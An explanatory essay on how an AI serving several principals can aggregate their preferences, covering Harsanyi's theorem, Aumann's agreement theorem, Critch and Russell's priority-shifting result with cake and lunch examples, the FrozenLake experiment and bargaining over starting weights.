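# Whose forecasts and whose values: how an AI can combine the preferences of several people who disagree

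## Two kinds of disagreement and the terms needed to discuss them

Preference aggregation is the study of how to reach one decision from the views of several people. Economists laid much of its groundwork in the 1950s for decisions made by whole societies, but the same problem arises for any machine that acts for more than one person. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) lists some such machines that people might want: an office assistant that a team controls, domestic robots that a family controls, and a security system that several companies or countries share.

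In the smallest version of the family case, a household robot works for Alice and Bob and has to lay the table for Saturday's lunch with friends. Alice wants to eat in the garden and Bob wants to eat indoors. The robot cannot tell from this why they disagree. Bob may expect rain while Alice expects sun, or they may both expect sun but Bob hates eating near wasps. A good forecast could settle the first disagreement but not the second, which is about what Bob likes.

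### The terms, worked through on one lunch

Alice and Bob are the robot's *principals*, the people or organisations on whose behalf a machine acts.

A principal's *beliefs* are the probabilities they assign to what may happen. On Friday evening Alice puts the chance of rain at 20% and Bob puts it at 60%. These are their *priors*, their beliefs before seeing any evidence. At eight on Saturday morning they both see dark clouds. *Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for revising beliefs in response to evidence. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of seeing the evidence if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that dark clouds appear on 90% of mornings before a wet lunch and 30% of mornings before a dry one. Alice gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for rain and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for dry weather,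 so her new belief, or *posterior*, in rain is 0.18 / 0.42, about 43%. The same calculation gives Bob about 82%, so they are still far apart even though both updated correctly on the same evidence.

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number that expresses how much a principal values it. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives these numbers from gambles. For example, we can assign 10 to a dry lunch in the garden and 0 to a soaked one. If Alice is indifferent between lunch indoors and a gamble with a 60% chance of the dry lunch and a 40% chance of the soaked one, then lunch indoors has a utility of 6 for her.

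*Expected utility* is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. On Friday, the garden's expected utility for Alice is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, against 6 for indoors, so she wants to eat in the garden. If Bob has the same utilities but thinks the chance of rain is 60%, the garden's expected utility for him is only 4, so he wants to eat indoors. He would make the same request if he shared Alice's forecast but valued lunch indoors at 9. A robot that hears only his request can't tell whether he disagrees with Alice about the weather or about the value of eating indoors.

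A *policy* is a complete plan for what the machine does after every possible history of observations. "Garden, whatever happens" is a policy, and so is "check the sky at eight, go indoors if there are dark clouds, otherwise use the garden". Alice and the Bob who has her utilities but his own gloomy forecast both prefer the plan that checks the sky to what they first asked for. By Alice's probabilities, it is worth about 8.1, slightly more than the 8 she expects from using the garden regardless. By Bob's, it is worth about 6.8, more than the 6 he expects from staying indoors regardless.

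A policy is *Pareto optimal* when no alternative is better for one principal without being worse for another. "Garden, whatever happens" is not Pareto optimal, because checking the sky is better for both Alice and Bob. In Critch and Russell's definition, each principal judges the policies by his or her own probabilities, as Alice and Bob did here.

Alice and Bob made all those judgements *ex ante*, meaning before the uncertainty was resolved. *Ex post* judgements are made afterwards. If the sky is clear at eight and a shower arrives at one, the plan has delivered 0 to everybody, but it was still a good plan on Friday. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* that one can apply the Pareto test at either moment. Critch and Russell apply it ex ante.

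### Harsanyi's theorem

Alice and Bob can also agree on the forecast but differ in their values. Suppose Bob accepts Alice's 20% chance of rain but values lunch indoors at 9, while Alice values it at 6. Lunch in the garden is then worth 8 to each of them. Both choices are Pareto optimal, since switching from either one to the other makes somebody worse off.

So for one lunch the Pareto test settles nothing. It is much more restrictive for someone who has to rank every possible gamble consistently, and the economist John Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, worked out how restrictive. In Mongin and Pivato's statement of his theorem, each individual ranks gambles by expected utility, and so does whoever judges for the group. That judge also respects unanimity: indifferent when everyone is indifferent, and in favour of an option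 when someone prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. It follows that the group's utility W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities,

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b,

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are all positive and b is a constant that makes no difference to any choice. Critch and Russell restate the result for machines. When the principals share the same beliefs, a Pareto optimal policy is one that maximises the expected value of a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights stay fixed for as long as the machine runs. In the lunch example, the robot should choose the garden if Alice has more than a third of the total weight and go indoors if she has less.

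Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use almost no mathematics to argue that the group's values should be a sum of its members' values. In one arrangement, a fair coin decides whether the robot does a favour for both Alice and Bob or for neither. In another, the coin decides which one of them gets a favour. Each has an even chance of a favour either way, so neither prefers one arrangement to the other, and by the unanimity condition the group must rate them as equally good. If "no favours" counts as zero, half the value of favours for both therefore equals half the value of a favour for Alice alone plus half the value of a favour for Bob alone. Doubling both sides shows that the value of favours for both is the sum of the values of the two separate favours.

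The theorem leaves the weights open, and each weight mixes a conversion of units with a judgement about how much that person counts. If Alice's scale ran from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10, her weight would have to fall to a tenth of what it was to produce the same choices. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, accepted that nobody can add up different people's utilities until they are in common units, and that this means comparing how much different people gain from a change. He thought we make such comparisons all the time, for instance when we give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most, though he expected us to make significant errors.

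People have also long disputed whether the sum has any moral standing. Harsanyi believed his theorem gave a proper foundation to utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Amartya Sen objected that utilities derived from preferences between gambles need not measure well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Adding up utilities then favours five units of well-being for each of two people over ten for one and none for the other, although total well-being is the same. They agree with Sen that utilitarianism needs a further premise. A designer of shared machines can rely on a more modest reading of the theorem, though. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Critch said that he uses it as a description and not as a moral rule, and that many reasonable-looking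 ways of combining preferences are weighted sums.

The most important assumption here is that people share the same beliefs. Harsanyi's theorem concerns what economists call risk, where the probabilities are given, as in roulette. Mongin and Pivato contrast this with a horse race, where bettors form their own probabilities. The argument with the favours works because Alice and Bob both regard the coin as fair. But they disagree about rain, and the robot needs a single probability of rain to calculate the expected value of a weighted sum. Critch told Filan that Harsanyi's assumption is not even stated explicitly, but is left in the background as if everybody had access to the facts.

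### Why rational people would go on disagreeing about facts

Alice and Bob might be able to resolve their disagreement if both are reasonable and each knows that the other is. Bob's 60% should make Alice reconsider her own estimate, because he may have read a forecast that she missed. They could compare notes until they agreed, and Harsanyi's theorem would apply again.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people must give an event the same probability, even if they have different information, when two conditions hold. First, they must have a *common prior*, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Second, their current probabilities for the event must be *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

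In Aumann's example, two people have a coin of unknown bias, and both start out thinking every bias equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3; the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Agreement is harder to reach if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Three heads in four tosses also leads to 2/3, so neither can work out the other's evidence from the number alone, and each may give more weight to their own tosses. But each can also learn from the other's revised number, and Aumann's result implies that if they keep announcing and revising, they will eventually agree.

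The proof starts with the set of all situations that remain possible at some level of "she knows that he knows". This set divides into parts, one for each piece of information Alice might have had. Because her probability is common knowledge, it is the same for every part, so it must also be her probability given the whole set. The same reasoning applies to Bob. Since they share a prior, their probabilities given the whole set must be equal.

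Knowing each other's probabilities is not enough to guarantee agreement, as a small counterexample from Aumann shows. There are four equally likely cases, and some event happens in cases 1 and 4. Alice learns only whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Bob learns only whether it is case 4. If it is case 1, Alice gives the event a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 1/3. Each can work out the other's probability, yet they still differ. Bob cannot rule out case 3, in which Alice would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. He therefore does not know that Alice knows his probability, so the chain of knowing what the other knows is incomplete.

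Aumann himself had doubts about how much this result tells us about actual people. The common prior it assumes goes back to Harsanyi, who argued that differences in probability should come only from differences in information. Aumann remarked that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily", and that one might count this as evidence against Harsanyi's view. He did not think it conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias.

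Critch went further when Filan asked him about the theorem. In his view, neither condition comes close to describing real people. However one defines a person's prior, it dates from before that person had met many others, and people differ in genes, culture and education. He also doubted that people in a dispute have common knowledge of what they disagree about. Two people arguing over privacy from AI systems might arrive at a testable prediction, that people without a certain kind of privacy will end up distressed, and go home satisfied that they disagree about it. They may never have checked whether they mean the same thing by "distressed". Critch said, as a figure of speech rather than a measurement, that real people reach perhaps 0.3 on a scale where the theorem requires 1.

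However, his two objections have different implications for whether talking can resolve a disagreement. If priors differ, Alice and Bob can share everything they know and still be at 43% and 82%, as they were after the clouds. If they lack common knowledge, more talk should help, and Critch said that in his experience it always uncovers some confusion or some difference in information. That is a reason to get principals talking before a machine starts weighing them against each other, and he hopes for mechanisms that would let the people who govern powerful AI systems share what they know. Critch and Russell's mathematics, meanwhile, assumes that the principals have common knowledge of one another's beliefs when they create the machine. By Aumann's theorem, principals who update correctly can then disagree only because their priors differ. Critch and Russell call the common-knowledge assumption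 critical and leave removing it to future work.

Filan suggested that people might also reason their way to a better prior. Critch agreed, but said that someone who does this is not behaving as a Bayesian at that moment. Real people and computers change their beliefs just by thinking, without any new observation, and he considered it a major shortcoming that his framework doesn't account for this.

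### Forecasts, values, and the link between them

Suppose Alice and Bob have talked until midnight on Friday and their forecasts are still 20% and 60%. The robot could use Alice's forecast, use Bob's, or merge the two into a single number, which is called opinion pooling. It could also keep both forecasts and judge how well a plan serves each person by that person's own probabilities.

Setting Harsanyi's weights means deciding whose values the AI should serve, and how much. That decision would still be necessary even if Alice and Bob assigned exactly the same probability to rain.

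Should the robot give more weight to the values of people who forecast well? Suppose Alice's forecasts keep coming true and Bob's do not. It seems sensible for the robot to trust her more about the weather, but it is much less obvious that it should also care more about where she likes to eat. Yet a policy that looks good to both of them on Friday, when each judges it by their own forecast, may give her preferences more weight through what this report calls priority shifting. This means that a principal's weight rises or falls with the probability they gave to what the machine later observed.

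## Why weight must follow each person's predictions

Shifts in whose preferences get priority are a by-product of betting. Critch and Russell begin with an example in which Alice and Bob disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. Neither will ever need the answer, but they can still bet $100 on it. Whoever holds the stakes then has to find out the date, because it determines whom to pay. A robot that serves both Alice and Bob can also hold the stakes of a bet, but the winner receives the robot's service instead of money.

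### The bet on the cake

In Critch and Russell's main example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will either give the whole cake to one of them or cut it in half. Each of them values no cake at 0, half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and each knows what the other thinks.

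Cutting the cake in half is worth 20 to each of them. Another plan is to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 from this plan. Bob is just as sure of green, so he also expects 27. Both prefer this plan to an equal split, so the equal split is not Pareto optimal.

Alice and Bob can't both be right about the colour. An onlooker who gives red a probability of p expects the plan to be worth 30p to Alice and 30(1 − p) to Bob. The total is 30 whatever p is, while an equal split gives a total of 40. The plan appeals to Alice and Bob only because each judges it by a different forecast, just as both sides of a bet on a horse expect to come out ahead. They also have to disagree strongly for it to appeal to them. If each were only 60% sure of their colour, the plan would be worth 18 to each, and both would rather split the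 cake.

A robot that maximises a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights, as Harsanyi's theorem prescribes for people with the same beliefs, cannot carry out this plan. Let r be Alice's share of the total weight and 1 − r be Bob's. The robot sees the cake before it chooses, but the colour doesn't affect how much anyone will enjoy eating it. So the robot compares the same three numbers whatever the colour: 30r for giving Alice the whole cake, 20 for splitting it, and 30(1 − r) for giving it all to Bob.

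| Alice's share of the weight (r) | What the robot does with a cake of either colour | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/3 | gives it all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | splits it | 20 | 20 |
| above 2/3 | gives it all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

When two actions score the same, the robot could choose between them by the cake's colour, so ties need a separate check. At exactly r = 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same. The robot could then split a red cake and give all of a green one to Bob, which is a small bet worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob. But no value of r makes "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" tie for best, so tie-breaking can't produce the plan worth 27 to each. Critch and Russell go through these cases to prove that under every policy with fixed weights, at least one of the two expects less than 27.

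To carry out the plan, the robot has to favour Alice after it sees red and Bob after it sees green. Critch and Russell's theorem shows exactly how much the weights have to change, for any number of decisions in a row.

### Each principal's outlook as a decision problem

Most shared machines would act many times and learn something between actions. The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It includes the states the environment might be in, the actions the machine can take, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. The machine receives observations instead of seeing the state directly, and the model gives the probability of each observation in each state. A household robot's camera may show a closed bedroom door, for example, which is only weak evidence about whether the baby behind it is asleep. The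 model also includes a utility function and a fixed number of time steps. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Critch and Russell describe each principal with a POMDP that records what that principal believes and wants. Since there is only one robot, with one set of motors and sensors, the principals' POMDPs must have the same actions, possible observations and number of steps. Everything else can differ. Alice and Bob may disagree about how the world responds to the robot's actions, how reliable its camera is, or even what kinds of states exist. Each utility function applies to the whole sequence of states and doesn't have to be a sum of rewards collected along the way. A principal may care, for instance, that the robot finishes whatever it starts.

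To find Bob's probability for a complete history, we multiply his probabilities for the first state, each observation and each change of state by the probability that the policy assigns to each action. We calculate Alice's probability the same way. Both of them know the policy, so the factors for the robot's actions are identical, and neither person gains weight by predicting what the robot will do. Their relative weight changes only according to how well each of them predicts what the robot will observe, given what it does. Critch and Russell write the probability of the observations given the actions as P(observations | do(actions)). The "do", a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that the actions are treated as simply set and not as evidence about the world.

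Each person's weight also depends on what the robot observes, rather than on the facts behind its observations. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, Alice and Bob disagree about the color the robot's sensors will register when it looks at the cake, and the calculations come out the same. If a faulty camera makes a green cake look red, Alice gets the cake, because she gave a higher probability than Bob did to the camera showing red.

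### The proof

The proof begins by plotting every policy as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, each calculated from that person's own beliefs. The cake example has nine policies that involve no chance, because the robot has three options for a red cake and three for a green one. Five of these policies lie at the corners of the upper right edge of the graph, where neither person can gain unless the other loses.

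| If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
| all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |

An equal split whatever the colour, at 20 and 20, is well inside this edge.

The robot can also mix policies by drawing a random number before it does anything else. If it tosses a fair coin between the plan worth 27 to each and the plan worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob, the mixture is worth 22.5 to Alice and 28 to Bob, exactly halfway between the two points. Mixtures fill in all the gaps, so the points form a solid shape with no dents, which mathematicians call *convex*. For any point on the outer edge of a convex shape, there is a straight line that touches the shape at that point and has the whole of the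 shape on one side. The slope of the line gives us two weights, w₁ for Alice and w₂ for Bob, such that the chosen point has the highest possible value of

w₁ × (Alice's expected utility) + w₂ × (Bob's expected utility).

With weights of one half each, the bet on the colour scores 27. The plans worth 29 to one person and 18 to the other each score 23.5, and the equal split scores 20.

So every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of this kind. Any policy that maximises such a sum is also Pareto optimal if both weights are positive, because a change that was better for one person and no worse for the other would raise the sum. If Bob's weight is zero, though, a robot could maximise the sum while wasting something that only Bob wanted, which a Pareto optimal policy would not do. Critch avoids this problem with a looser definition, under which a policy fails to be Pareto optimal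 only if some alternative is better for both people.

This sum looks very much like Harsanyi's, and its weights stay fixed, but it applies to whole policies, judged in advance, with a different set of probabilities for each person. It doesn't yet determine what the robot should do after months of observations. Critch and Russell work that out by turning the problem into one that a single decision maker could face.

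Suppose that before the robot starts, somebody tosses a biased coin that the robot never sees. It lands on Alice's side with probability w₁ and on Bob's side with probability w₂. The world then works as the chosen person believes, and only that person's utility counts. The value of a policy in this game is w₁ times the utility Alice expects from it by her own beliefs, plus w₂ times the utility Bob expects by his, which is the weighted sum from the graph. So the best policy for the coin game is also the best policy for the weighted sum. The game has only one set of probabilities and one utility function, so the ordinary theory of rational choice for a single decision maker applies to it.

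A robot that plays this game well uses Bayesian updating, as Alice and Bob did with the dark clouds, to work out from its observations how the coin probably landed. The probability that the coin landed on a given principal's side is proportional to that principal's starting weight multiplied by the probability that the principal gave to what the robot has observed. With equal starting weights, a red cake gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice's side and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob's. After rescaling, the robot is 90% confident that the coin landed on Alice's side. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it to Bob is worth 3. The robot therefore gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and, by the same calculation, to Bob if it is green, which no fixed weights could make it do.

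For longer sequences the proof needs one more standard fact, the mathematician Richard Bellman's principle of optimality. A plan is the best one overall exactly when, after every history that could arise, the rest of the plan is the best way to continue. One can therefore start from the last step and work backwards, choosing the best action for each possible history. Applied to the coin game, this gives the theorem. After each history, a Pareto optimal policy chooses the action that maximises

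w₁ × P₁(observations | do(actions)) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations | do(actions)) × E₂[U₂].

Here P₁ stands for Alice's probabilities, and E₁[U₁] is the utility Alice expects, by her own updated beliefs, if the robot takes a given action and then keeps following the same rule. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the corresponding quantities for Bob. With more principals, the sum has one term for each. The formula doesn't rescale the weights to add up to one, because dividing every term by the same number doesn't change which action scores highest.

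If both principals had assigned zero probability to what the robot then observed, every term in the sum is zero, so all actions tie and the theorem permits any of them.

Critch told Filan that the theorem is "just linear algebra" and is special only because somebody bothered to think about it. When Filan asked why nobody had proved it before 2017, Critch guessed that researchers who study decisions over time and those who study disagreement had rarely worked on each other's problems. Aumann's theorem, for instance, describes a single moment, not a series of decisions.

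### What the robot has to do

The formula requires the robot to judge each person's interests by that person's own beliefs. After the dark clouds appear, it uses Alice's 43% chance of rain to calculate how good a garden lunch would be for her, and Bob's 82% to calculate how good it would be for him.

It also has to shift the weights, and in the lunch example this happens in stages. Let Alice and Bob start with equal weights. On Friday evening, Alice's beliefs imply a 42% chance of dark clouds at eight the next morning (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), and Bob's imply 66%. When the clouds appear, Bob's share of the weight rises from 50% to 61%, hours before anybody knows whether it will rain. If it then rains, his share rises to 75%. If it stays dry, his share drops to 33%. The new weights don't affect lunch, because Alice and Bob both preferred the plan that checks the sky. The weights would matter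 the next time their tastes conflict, for example when the robot has to pick a film for the evening.

Harsanyi's rule is the special case in which Alice and Bob have the same beliefs. They then always give the same probability to what the robot observes, so that probability multiplies every term equally and can be ignored. The robot therefore maximises a weighted sum of utilities with fixed weights.

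In the opposite special case, Alice and Bob want exactly the same things and differ only in their forecasts. The formula then reduces to ordinary Bayesian reasoning about which forecaster to trust, which is uncontroversial. The result seems strange when their values differ as well, because the same multiplication that makes the robot trust the better forecaster also makes it serve that forecaster's wishes. Critch calls this a little counterintuitive, but he stresses that he did not assume it. It follows from requiring the policy to be Pareto optimal.

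He offers two ways of understanding it. One is that the robot settles bets. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Alice can ask for more weight if they appear and offer Bob more weight if they don't, and both will gladly agree. With equal starting weights, the theorem would give Alice about 82% of the weight if the Horsemen appear and Bob about 89% if they don't. If the robot could settle another bet that both people would like to make, its policy is not yet Pareto optimal. The theorem therefore describes a robot that has already taken on every bet its principals would both want to make, including those they wouldn't have recognized as bets.

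His other reading takes the hidden coin more literally. The coin is a fiction that ties facts to values: either Alice is right about the world and has the correct goals, or Bob is right on both counts. Critch notes that people often regard mixing facts and values as a category error, but that many people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world. He suggests that someone who acted on a mixture of outlooks might shift towards one set of values as the evidence came in and experience this as discovering a moral truth. He presents no evidence that human minds work this way, and the proof doesn't depend on it.

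### Why anyone would insist on Pareto optimality

All of this follows only if the principals want a Pareto optimal policy. Critch told Filan that he wants one because it makes deals more likely to succeed. Two parties will share a machine only if each prefers the joint plan to what they would do on their own, which negotiators call the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Critch, for example, could have spent the day writing instead of recording the podcast, and Filan could have interviewed somebody else. A mediator rarely knows exactly how good these alternatives are. If a plan leaves out something Alice could have had without making Bob worse off, it may fall just short of what she needs, and she will turn down a deal that she could have accepted.

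The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2017), which announced Critch's result, applies the same reasoning to groups developing advanced AI. These groups disagree widely about how hard it is to make such systems safe. They would have less reason to race if they could agree on a policy for a shared system that each preferred to racing the others, but a simple compromise between their goals may not be attractive enough for all of them to agree.

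However, Critch does not recommend running shared machines the way the theorem describes. He told Filan that "a lot of bad outcomes" result from these dynamics, and that a plan designed only to secure agreement may exploit people's differences in belief at the expense of fairness. The theorem shows what negotiators commit themselves to if they demand a policy that nobody could improve on in advance.

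### What the proof takes for granted

The principals need common knowledge of the policy as well as of one another's beliefs. Critch and Russell add that a lasting disagreement that the machine could not help them resolve would be enough. The assumption matters because betting against someone who is better informed is usually a mistake. If Alice knows that Bob has looked inside the cake box, she should want to hear what he saw before she bets her half of the cake on red. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information. But MIRI notes that nobody has worked out how people would make such trades in practice.

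The robot also needs a full memory, meaning that each action can depend on everything it has observed and done. Every observation changes the weights a little, and a robot that forgot the colour of the cake could not settle the bet about it.

Without the option to randomise at the outset, the theorem can fail. Suppose that a robot can choose only between 10 for Alice and nothing for Bob, 10 for Bob and nothing for Alice, and 4 for each. The compromise of 4 each is Pareto optimal, but no pair of weights would select it. With weights that add up to one, the compromise always scores 4, while at least one of the other options scores 5 or more. If the robot can toss a fair coin between the two extremes, each person expects 5, so the compromise is no longer Pareto optimal and no longer a counterexample to the theorem. Critch specifies that the robot draws its random number once, before it receives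 any input, and then sticks to the policy selected by the draw. The number may affect the world only through the robot's actions.

Commitment is harder to guarantee. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob is due to get nothing, and he would be much better off if he could persuade or force the robot to cut it in half. Critch and Russell note that contracts of this kind help only if the principals remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. The issue doesn't arise in their model because the principals do nothing after choosing the policy. Real owners can still give their machine new orders, complain or unplug it, and Critch and Russell leave this problem for later research.

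Critch's earlier version also mentions that the model sharply separates the machine from its environment, a simplification that would be inappropriate for a program that others could copy or simulate.

Even with all these assumptions, the theorem does not determine the starting weights. A robot that always gives Alice the whole cake is also Pareto optimal, although Bob would never agree to buy it.

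### A robot on a frozen lake

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built and tested a small agent that follows the theorem. They used FrozenLake, a simple game in which an agent moves across a grid of squares towards a goal. They gave the game two kinds of goal, one for each principal.

If we reuse the names from the cake example, Alice wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that the ice is not slippery, so every move succeeds. Bob wants the agent to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 0.2 probability of failing and taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent starts with some probability that it is in Alice's world, where only reaching goal 1 is rewarded, and assigns the remaining probability to Bob's world, where only reaching goal 2 is rewarded. This implements the hidden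 coin from the proof. To find a policy, Desai and colleagues used point-based value iteration, a planning method that keeps the calculation manageable by using a sample of possible beliefs, in this case 331 belief points, rather than all of them.

In the first test, Alice was right and no move ever failed. The agent initially headed for goal 2, in the top right corner, as Bob wanted. Each successful move counted slightly against Bob, because Alice had given it a probability of 1 and he had given it only 0.8. By frame 9 of the recording, the agent had made eight successful moves in a row. Bob's beliefs gave such a run a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the odds had moved in Alice's favour by a factor of about six. At that point the agent turned down towards goal 1. When the agent turns depends on the starting weights and the positions of the goals, as well as on the two principals' beliefs.

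The second test used the same policy in Bob's slippery world, where the agent slipped on its first move. Alice had given a slip a probability of zero, so her weight immediately fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. Her weight could never have recovered, because zero multiplied by any later probability is still zero. In the first test, eight observations against Bob only reduced his weight, because he, unlike Alice, had allowed for both success and failure.

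Someone who expects nothing more from a shared agent may be tempted to end the cooperation, so Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would see their own prospects. At each step of both recordings, they ran 100 simulations of how the game might continue in the world that principal believed in, and averaged the rewards. Alice's estimate dropped sharply at once in the slippery world, while Bob's estimate in the other world stayed high until frame 9 before dropping sharply.

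Bob was confident even though his weight had been shrinking with every move. The simulations followed his beliefs, which gave each new move a one in five chance of producing the slip that would eliminate Alice for good. Until the agent turned, it was also still heading for his goal. He never has to conclude that he was wrong about the ice, because by his beliefs a run of eight successes is bad luck that happens about one time in six. A real principal in his position might therefore raise no objection while the weights were moving and then object strongly once the agent changed course.

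The theorem already guarantees that the weights will shift, so the experiment could not have refuted it. The grid experiment shows that an existing planning method can carry out the rule, and it gives some idea of the timing, which was gradual in one case and instant in the other. The demonstration is very small, and one of the three reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper pointed out that the game has very few states. Their reports are public in NeurIPS's *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). The agent can also always see which square it is on, whereas the theory deals with machines that see only part of their surroundings. Another reviewer asked for experiments with such partial visibility.

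The reviewers also worried about where the beliefs come from. Desai and colleagues gave the agent complete and exact models of each principal's beliefs. One reviewer objected to "reinforcement learning" in the title because the agent calculates its policy from models it has from the start and learns nothing from rewards. Real people may be unwilling to reveal their beliefs or unable to state them precisely enough for the calculation, and some may not have exact probabilities in mind.

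In the same set of reviews, one reviewer, who called the paper "conceptually genius", doubted that human principals would accept a Pareto optimal deal in this situation or feel good about it, because people often seem to prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else. A larger grid could not answer this objection. The simulations estimate what Bob should expect, by his own beliefs, after the agent turns away from his goal, but they do not include the possibility that he leaves the deal.

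## How starting weights and prior beliefs decide who prevails

The theorem holds for any starting weights, so Alice and Bob still have to agree on weights before the robot can act. The cake example used equal weights. Trying every other value shows how much they have at stake when they bargain over the weights, and how much depends on how confident they are in their forecasts.

### The cake, for every starting weight

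Let w be Alice's starting weight and 1 − w be Bob's. As before, Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure it will be green, and each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. A red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, because she gave red nine times the probability that he did, and a green cake divides the ratio by nine. The robot then gives the whole cake to whoever has more than two thirds of the weight, and splits it if neither does.

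To get any of a red cake, Alice needs odds of at least 1 to 2 after the robot has seen it. Her starting odds must therefore be at least 1 to 18, a share of 1/19. To get all of a red cake, she needs odds of at least 2 to 1 afterwards, so she must start with at least 2 to 9, a share of 2/11. For a green cake, the same calculation gives starting shares of 9/11 to get any of it and 18/19 to get all of it.

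| Alice's starting share (w) | If the cake is red | If the cake is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/19 (about 5%) | all to Bob | all to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| from 1/19 to 2/11 (about 18%) | half each | all to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| from 2/11 to 9/11 (about 82%) | all to Alice | all to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| from 9/11 to 18/19 (about 95%) | all to Alice | half each | 29 | 18 |
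| above 18/19 | all to Alice | all to Alice | 30 | 0 |

Nearly two thirds of the possible starting weights lead to the same plan. For example, the robot's plan for this cake is the same whether Alice starts with 30% or 70% of the weight. Her starting weight could still affect what the robot decides next, because after a red cake she would have 79% of the weight if she started with 30%, and 95% if she started with 70%.

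How confident each person is also affects who prevails. Suppose Alice starts with 90% of the weight, so that she gets all of a red cake and half of a green one. If she were 99% sure of red instead of 90%, and Bob's beliefs stayed the same, a green cake would reduce the ratio of her weight to Bob's by a factor of 90 instead of 9, from 9 to 1 down to 1 to 10, and Bob would get all of it. She would gain nothing in exchange, because she already gets all of a red cake. But she would hardly object, since she sees only a 1% chance of losing 20 units of utility, an average loss of 0.2. Overconfident principals willingly give up a great deal in situations they consider very unlikely.

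### Bargaining over the weights

Critch treats the choice of starting weights as a bargaining problem, in which neither side accepts a policy it expects to be worse than its best alternative to a deal. Suppose Alice and Bob will cut the cake in half themselves if they can't agree on how to program the robot, which is worth 20 to each. Every row of the table except the middle one leaves somebody expecting 18 or less, so w has to lie between 2/11 and 9/11.

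Choosing weights isn't always enough to reach a deal. Suppose instead that Alice's alternative is worth 20 to her and Bob's is worth 28 to him. No row of the table now suits them both, because 27 is too little for Bob and 18 is too little for Alice. A lottery could suit them both if, before seeing the cake, the robot chose at random between the plan worth 27 to each and the plan worth 18 to Alice and 29 to Bob. If it picks the first plan with a probability between 2/9 and 1/2, each of them does at least as well as without a deal. When w is exactly 2/11, both plans score the same, and so does every lottery between them. A robot told only to maximise the weighted sum might therefore pick a lottery that Alice or Bob would have refused. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly, so that the straight edges on the graph of possible policies become curves and each set of weights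 selects a single point.

The alternatives only narrow the range of acceptable weights. To choose within that range, Critch points to the bargaining theory that the mathematician John Nash pioneered in 1950. He recommends extending it to decisions over time but doesn't choose a rule himself. Nash's solution is the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over their alternatives. When each side's alternative is worth 20, the plan worth 27 to each has a product of 7 × 7 = 49, and no other policy has a larger one.

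Like the weights in Harsanyi's sum, starting weights mean nothing until the principals have settled the scale of their utilities. If Alice and Bob have equal weights, doubling every number in Alice's utility function has the same effect as raising her weight from 1/2 to 2/3. She would have to multiply her numbers by more than 4.5 to get half of a green cake as well as a whole red one, and by more than 18 to get the whole cake whether it is red or green.

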